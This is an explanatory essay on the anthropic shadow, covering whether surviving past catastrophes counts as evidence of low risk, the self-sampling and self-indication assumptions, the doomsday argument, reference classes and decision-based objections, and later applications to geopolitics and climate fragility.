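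Thomas argues that there is no bias to correct, even with a fixed timetable, because lasting long enough to develop science is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take that survival as given, which leaves this evidence out. The full evidence is that humans have lasted 200,000 years and developed science within that time. The probability of this is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that humans develop science in 200,000 years if they survive that long. The second factor is the same for every extinction rate, so the odds return to a million to one in all the models.

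The other estimate is Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on vacuum decay. They thought that Earth's survival could not rule out the hypothesis that vacuum decay typically sterilizes a region like ours every 10,000 years and that Earth has been lucky. At that rate, the chance of a given region lasting the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang is about one in 10 to the power of 595,000. Thomas considers this overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis.

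Tegmark and Bostrom instead relied on Earth's late formation, and concluded with 95% confidence that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas points out that this again takes the existence of observers as given. If you count their existence as evidence, the time it took for Earth to form and for observers to evolve doesn't affect the comparison, because neither depends on the rate of vacuum decay. The comparison then depends only on the probability of lasting 13.7 billion years, which is below 5% for any average shorter than about 4.5 billion years.

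The same formula would nearly double their 99.9% limit, from 1.1 billion years to about 2 billion. This matters little for the safety of particle accelerators, since the natural risk is tiny on either calculation.

### How much a short record can show

Survival is much weaker evidence about newer dangers. Suppose you went into a bunker in 1956, unsure whether the Cold War was stable, with a 25% chance of nuclear war over the following decades, or unstable, with a 75% chance. You come out in 2020 and learn there was no war. That outcome had a 75% chance if the Cold War was stable and a 25% chance if it was unstable, so the odds shift by three to one in favour of stability. If you had begun with even odds, you would now be 75% confident that the Cold War was stable. But if you had thought instability 99 times as likely as stability, you would still be 97% confident of instability, so you can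 count survival as evidence and still think you were lucky.

The blogger Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, makes the same point with a more detailed estimate. If the Cuban missile crisis had a 25% chance of turning into nuclear war, and an equally serious crisis has a 4% chance of happening each year, then the risk of nuclear war is 1% per year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for the next 62 years is only a little better than even.

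The more firmly you held the estimate, the less those 62 years should lower it. The 1% falls to 0.637% if it was just the average of a wide range of possible risks, but only to 0.986% if you were almost sure the true figure was close to 1%.

If these starting beliefs are beta distributions, the standard form for this kind of problem, the broad one is equivalent to about 110 years of earlier observations and the narrow one to more than 4,000. Another 62 years of data therefore changes the broad belief noticeably and the narrow one very little. Dynomight favours a broad starting belief because the politics that might lead to nuclear war are too complicated for anyone to be sure of a precise figure.

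Dynomight thinks that people who disagree about whether survival is evidence of low risk are often making different assumptions about the risk. Suppose each guest at a dinner party has to play Russian roulette. If some revolvers are fully loaded and the others are empty, a guest who survives knows that it is safe to play again with the same revolver. If every revolver has bullets in half its chambers, a guest who survives learns nothing about the next shot, because the guest already knew the odds. The remaining guests would draw the same conclusions if nobody died and everyone fired at the ground instead, with those whose guns went off going home.

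This also explains why it seems foolish to defend a dangerous hobby by pointing out that you are still alive. Dynomight's example is juggling chainsaws. A few months without an accident is some evidence that it's safe, but far too little to outweigh the obvious reasons to think it's dangerous.

The million-to-one odds against a high rate of natural extinction come from 200,000 years of exposure, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that these odds don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced. A technology that has existed for ten years gives us at most ten years of survival to count. If we start from Dynomight's broad belief in a 1% annual risk, ten years without a disaster would lower the estimate only to about 0.92%. For such a technology, Sempere's evidence about causes could easily matter more than the survival record, even if the record is as informative as his critics say.

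## Assumptions about observers that could bring the shadow back

Whether Jack and Jill can reason about eruptions as they would about coin flips depends on whether the number of people who ever live should affect their estimates. Most of the disagreement is over which of two rules to use when reasoning about your own existence.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers in the actual world. You pick a possible world according to its starting probability, then pick one of its observers at random. Your reference class is the set of observers you might have been. It could include every conscious being, every human or only people alive today, and SSA doesn't specify which.

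Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number. If two worlds are otherwise equally likely but one has ten times as many observers, you start with odds of ten to one that you live in the larger one.

### The doomsday argument

SSA leads to the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. Suppose a fair coin toss next year will decide whether humanity dies out after 100 billion people have lived or after 100 trillion have. You are roughly the 50 billionth human, according to the figure Brewer and colleagues use. If all humans are in your reference class, your chance of having that position is 1 in 100 billion if humanity dies out early and 1 in 100 trillion if it doesn't. Your position therefore favours early extinction by 1,000 to 1, so under SSA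 you should be 99.9% confident that the coin will land on early extinction, even though it is fair.

SIA cancels this effect because it initially favors the long future by 1,000 to 1 for having more people in it. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends this reply by arguing that you are much more likely to exist at all if your species is long-lived.

The drawback of SIA is that it makes you confident the universe is crowded before you have looked at it, which is known as the presumptuous philosopher problem. In an example from Brewer and colleagues, Alice has spent her whole life in a jail cell. Using a closely related rule, she concludes from her own existence that life almost certainly arises on more than one in 1,000 suitable planets.

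### One inhabited planet

If there is only one inhabited planet, neither rule produces an anthropic shadow. Suppose a billion people live before the Cold War and, if humanity survives it, another billion live afterwards. The Cold War has either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and you initially consider the two equally likely. You then learn that you live after it.

Out of 1,000 possible worlds with the high risk, 10 survive, compared with 900 out of 1,000 with the low risk. Under SSA, someone drawn from any surviving world has a one in two chance of living after the war. That chance is the same at both levels of risk, so the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. Under SIA, surviving worlds count double because they have twice as many people, but this applies at both levels of risk, so the odds are again 90 to 1.

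Before you know when you live, SSA gives the high risk a probability of 50%, while SIA gives it about 35% because dangerous worlds tend to have fewer people. The two rules agree once you know when you live, because every world you could still be in has two billion people.

In a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter named Trammell gives a smaller example. A planet lasts for at most two years and has one observer each year. The risk of extinction at the end of the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, with even odds, and you find yourself in the second year. Under SSA, the probability of being the second-year observer is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if the risk is high and 9/10 × 1/2 = 9/20 if it is low. The probability that the risk is high is therefore:

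(1/4) / (1/4 + 9/20) = 5/14, or about 35.7%

SIA gives the same answer. So does ordinary updating on an event that kills nobody, such as a year without rain.

### More than one inhabited planet

Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that the two rules disagree if there are two such planets with the same unknown risk. Suppose you are on planet X in the second year. You are one of four observers who ever live if both planets have survived, and one of three if only yours has. With the high risk, each of these outcomes has a probability of 1/4, so the probability of being in your position is 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.146. With the low risk, it is 0.81 × 1/4 + 0.09 × 1/3 = 0.233. SSA now gives the high risk a probability of 38.5%, while SIA still gives it 35.7%.

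Trammell replied that this gap comes from the doomsday argument. Under SSA, finding yourself in the first year suggests that planets don't last, because short-lived planets have a larger share of their observers in that year. You drop some of this pessimism when you reach the second year, but not all of it if there are other planets, because you still don't know how many observers there are in total.

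Trammell illustrates this with a risk of either 50% or zero. With two planets, SSA gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 59% in the first year and 37% in the second. SIA gives it 50% and then 33%. Survival therefore reduces the odds of danger by a factor of about 2.4 under SSA, compared with 2 under SIA. This makes survival stronger evidence than usual, whereas the anthropic shadow was supposed to make it weaker. Finnveden found this reply convincing.

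### What a full shadow requires

Under a full anthropic shadow, your estimate in the second year would stay at its starting value of 50%. This requires many inhabited planets and a reference class that contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history. The table again uses risks of 1/2 and 1/10, and shows the probability that someone alive in the second year would assign to the high risk.

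| Inhabited planets | SIA | SSA, all observers | SSA, second-year observers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Two | 35.7% | 38.5% | 43.1% |
| A very large number | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50% |

In the bottom right-hand cell, at least some planets will almost certainly reach the second year at either level of risk. If you could only have been a second-year observer, you learn nothing about the level of risk from finding that you are one.

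The planets must also share the same unknown risk. If each planet had its own even chance of being dangerous and there were many planets, five out of every 14 second-year observers would live on dangerous ones, so the answer would be 35.7% even with the narrow reference class. The narrow class therefore makes no difference for a hazard that varies independently from planet to planet, as volcanic activity might, but it could matter for something that is the same everywhere, such as a law of physics.

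The main objection to this reference class is that it seems arbitrary. "The same point in history" is also hard to define for another planet. It could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years after someone first used language. Bostrom himself has argued that anthropic conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of reference class. Finnveden notes that the 2010 paper never mentions reference classes, so it doesn't argue for this one.

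Brewer and colleagues give another reason to reject it. In their method, the reference class must be at least as large as the group you are asking about. If Alice is Welsh and wants to know what share of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh, she must allow that she might have been anyone there. Similarly, estimating how many planets survive their first year requires a class that includes first-year observers. But this rule is part of their method, and a defender of SSA need not accept it.

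One advantage of the narrow class is that it blocks the doomsday argument, since you can't conclude anything from being early in history if you could not have lived at another time. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the shadow might need no more "weirdness" than other anthropic paradoxes do. Trammell expects any rule that produces a full shadow to be stranger than SSA or SIA.

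A variation on Russian roulette supports Trammell. Suppose a million people all fire the same model of gun, which goes off either 999 times in 1,000 or once in 1,000. About 1,000 people will survive in the first case and 999,000 in the second. If the survivors include only each other in their reference class, they will still think the two cases equally likely.

### Matching belief to known chances

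Thomas (2021) rejects SSA without relying on SIA. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* develops a version of the Principal Principle, the philosopher David Lewis's rule that your confidence in an outcome should usually equal its known chance. For example, if you know a coin is fair, you should be 50% confident that it will land heads.

The difficulty is deciding when to apply the rule, because your confidence can't match the known chance both before and after you learn your position in history. Suppose you know about the coin that will decide humanity's future, but you don't yet know which human you are. If you give each outcome 50% at this stage, you will be 99.9% confident of extinction once you learn your position. To give each outcome 50% after learning your position, you must start out 99.9% confident of the long future.

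Thomas thinks that once you know who you are, your credence should match the known chance. Otherwise, you couldn't reason about an ordinary coin without considering how the toss might affect the size of the population. He is content to "let the chips fall where they may" in the bizarre situation where you don't know who, where or when you are. On this view, Jack and Jill can treat eruptions like coin tosses, so there is no anthropic shadow.

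This is disputable because, before you know who you are, it implies the same extreme confidence in a long future as SIA does. Anyone who considers SIA presumptuous can object to this too, and a defender of SSA can insist that each side of a fair coin should get 50% from the start. But people only make decisions when they know roughly who they are, so if the rule has to fail at one stage, Thomas seems to have chosen the less harmful one. Finnveden adds that Jack and Jill would agree with each other even under SSA if they used the same reference class.

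### Objections from decision-making

One commenter defended the shadow by arguing that survivors should take their survival as given, but withdrew the argument as incoherent after considering the game with two guns.

Howard, another participant in the discussion of Thomas's paper, proposed a game in which Jack repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back. A red ball kills him. After an unknown number of rounds, he must either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% risk of death. Jill plays the same game, except that her earlier draws are harmless. Suppose both initially expect 15% of the balls to be red, but the true figure is 20%. Jill will probably see enough red balls to choose the fixed risk. Jack can reach the decision only if he has drawn no red balls, so he will always think the jar is safe. Howard concluded that Jack should stick to his original estimate.

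Finnveden asked whether Jack and Jill were supposed to have different beliefs or to act differently on the same beliefs. Howard then simulated the game, found that ordinary updating gave Jack the best strategy too, and withdrew the objection.

Suppose, for example, that half the jars contain 5% red balls and the other half 25%, so the average is 15%. Out of 1,000 Jacks, about 327 survive ten rounds, and 299 of them have the safer jar. If all the survivors draw again, about 22 die. If they all keep the original estimate of 15% and so choose the fixed risk, about 33 die. Drawing again is a mistake for the 28 survivors with the dangerous jar, but it is the right choice for the other 299.

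Another defence is that survival may change your beliefs, but not in a way that helps you decide what to do. Imagine a revolver with between one and five of its six chambers loaded, pointed at a valuable vase. You spin the cylinder before each shot. Every empty chamber wins you a prize, but a bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. You can stop at any time and keep the vase. If the first shot is worth taking, each empty chamber makes you more confident that you should continue, and the only evidence for stopping would be a bullet, which destroys the vase. If the first shot isn't worth taking, you don't take it, so you learn nothing.

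This is correct for that game, but it depends on being able to choose whether to start. Suppose the vase is worth two prizes and the five possible numbers of bullets are equally likely. Playing until the vase breaks would win you 1.74 prizes on average, so you should take the vase. If someone makes you fire once and the chamber is empty, your expected winnings from then on rise to 2.48 prizes, so you should keep playing. Nobody chose to expose humanity to asteroids and volcanoes, so we are more like the player who was made to fire.

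Another argument is that anyone who uses the anthropic shadow would, on reflection, decide not to. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land tails every time, and that heads will kill you. Before each toss you state the probability of heads, and a friend gets up to 1,000 cookies depending on how accurate you are, whether or not you survive. After seven tails, ordinary updating gives heads a probability of 1 in 258. If you learned nothing from surviving, it would still be 1 in 4. Someone choosing a policy before the game would choose the first answer, because the friend would get about 30 fewer cookies on average in the next round with the second.

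This argument is strongest for risks that arise during our lifetimes, since we can decide in advance how we will respond if we survive. It is weaker for ancient eruptions, because nobody was alive beforehand to make that decision.

You may be able to decide what to do without settling the probabilities. A commenter called quila argues that you could leave the odds at 50:50 and weight each possibility by how likely you are to be alive to act in it. In the Cold War example, there are 90 low-risk worlds with survivors for every high-risk world with survivors, so if the stakes in each world are similar, you would act as if the risk is low.

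### People who still use the anthropic shadow

Despite these criticisms, the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page still presents the anthropic shadow as a real bias and credits Ćirković and colleagues with a model to correct it.

*[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) extends the anthropic shadow to the future. It uses the strong self-sampling assumption, which treats you as a random draw from moments of experience instead of from whole lives. Futures in which civilization survives contain far more of these moments, so akarlin infers that we probably live in a history that leads to one of them. If artificial general intelligence is also close and likely to kill everyone, akarlin argues, something will probably delay it. akarlin suggests a bioterrorist attack linked to AI, or a war over Taiwan that destroys the supply of advanced chips, by the early 2030s. akarlin treats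 this extension of the shadow as a hypothesis and acknowledges that philosophers dispute it.

The inference has a gap, because a history about to end has as many people living today as one that will last, so once you know the date, the later moments no longer favour survival. To fill this gap, the essay suggests that we may be memories or simulations in the minds of future beings, and the argument depends heavily on that possibility. A commenter on akarlin's post compared the whole idea to believing in magic under another name.

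Alexey Turchin, who has written extensively about the shadow, replied to that commenter with an example from geology. Earth's atmosphere has come close to freezing the planet and to overheating it four times each, and last-minute events such as volcanic eruptions prevented disaster. Turchin thinks observation selection effects are the best explanation. They can explain why observers find such a history if there are many planets where things went differently. But an atmosphere that tends to correct itself would also produce a stable history, and by ordinary updating, our survival favours that explanation over luck.

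Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that correcting for the anthropic shadow usually shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years. The greater worry is what Turchin calls anthropic fragility. If we have survived by luck, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a surprisingly small human action could set it off. The main example is runaway global warming.

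Whether past luck implies fragility depends on the kind of luck. A tank that survived a dozen battles because every shell missed is as strong as before, but an old car that has kept running by luck may break down if you try a stunt in it.
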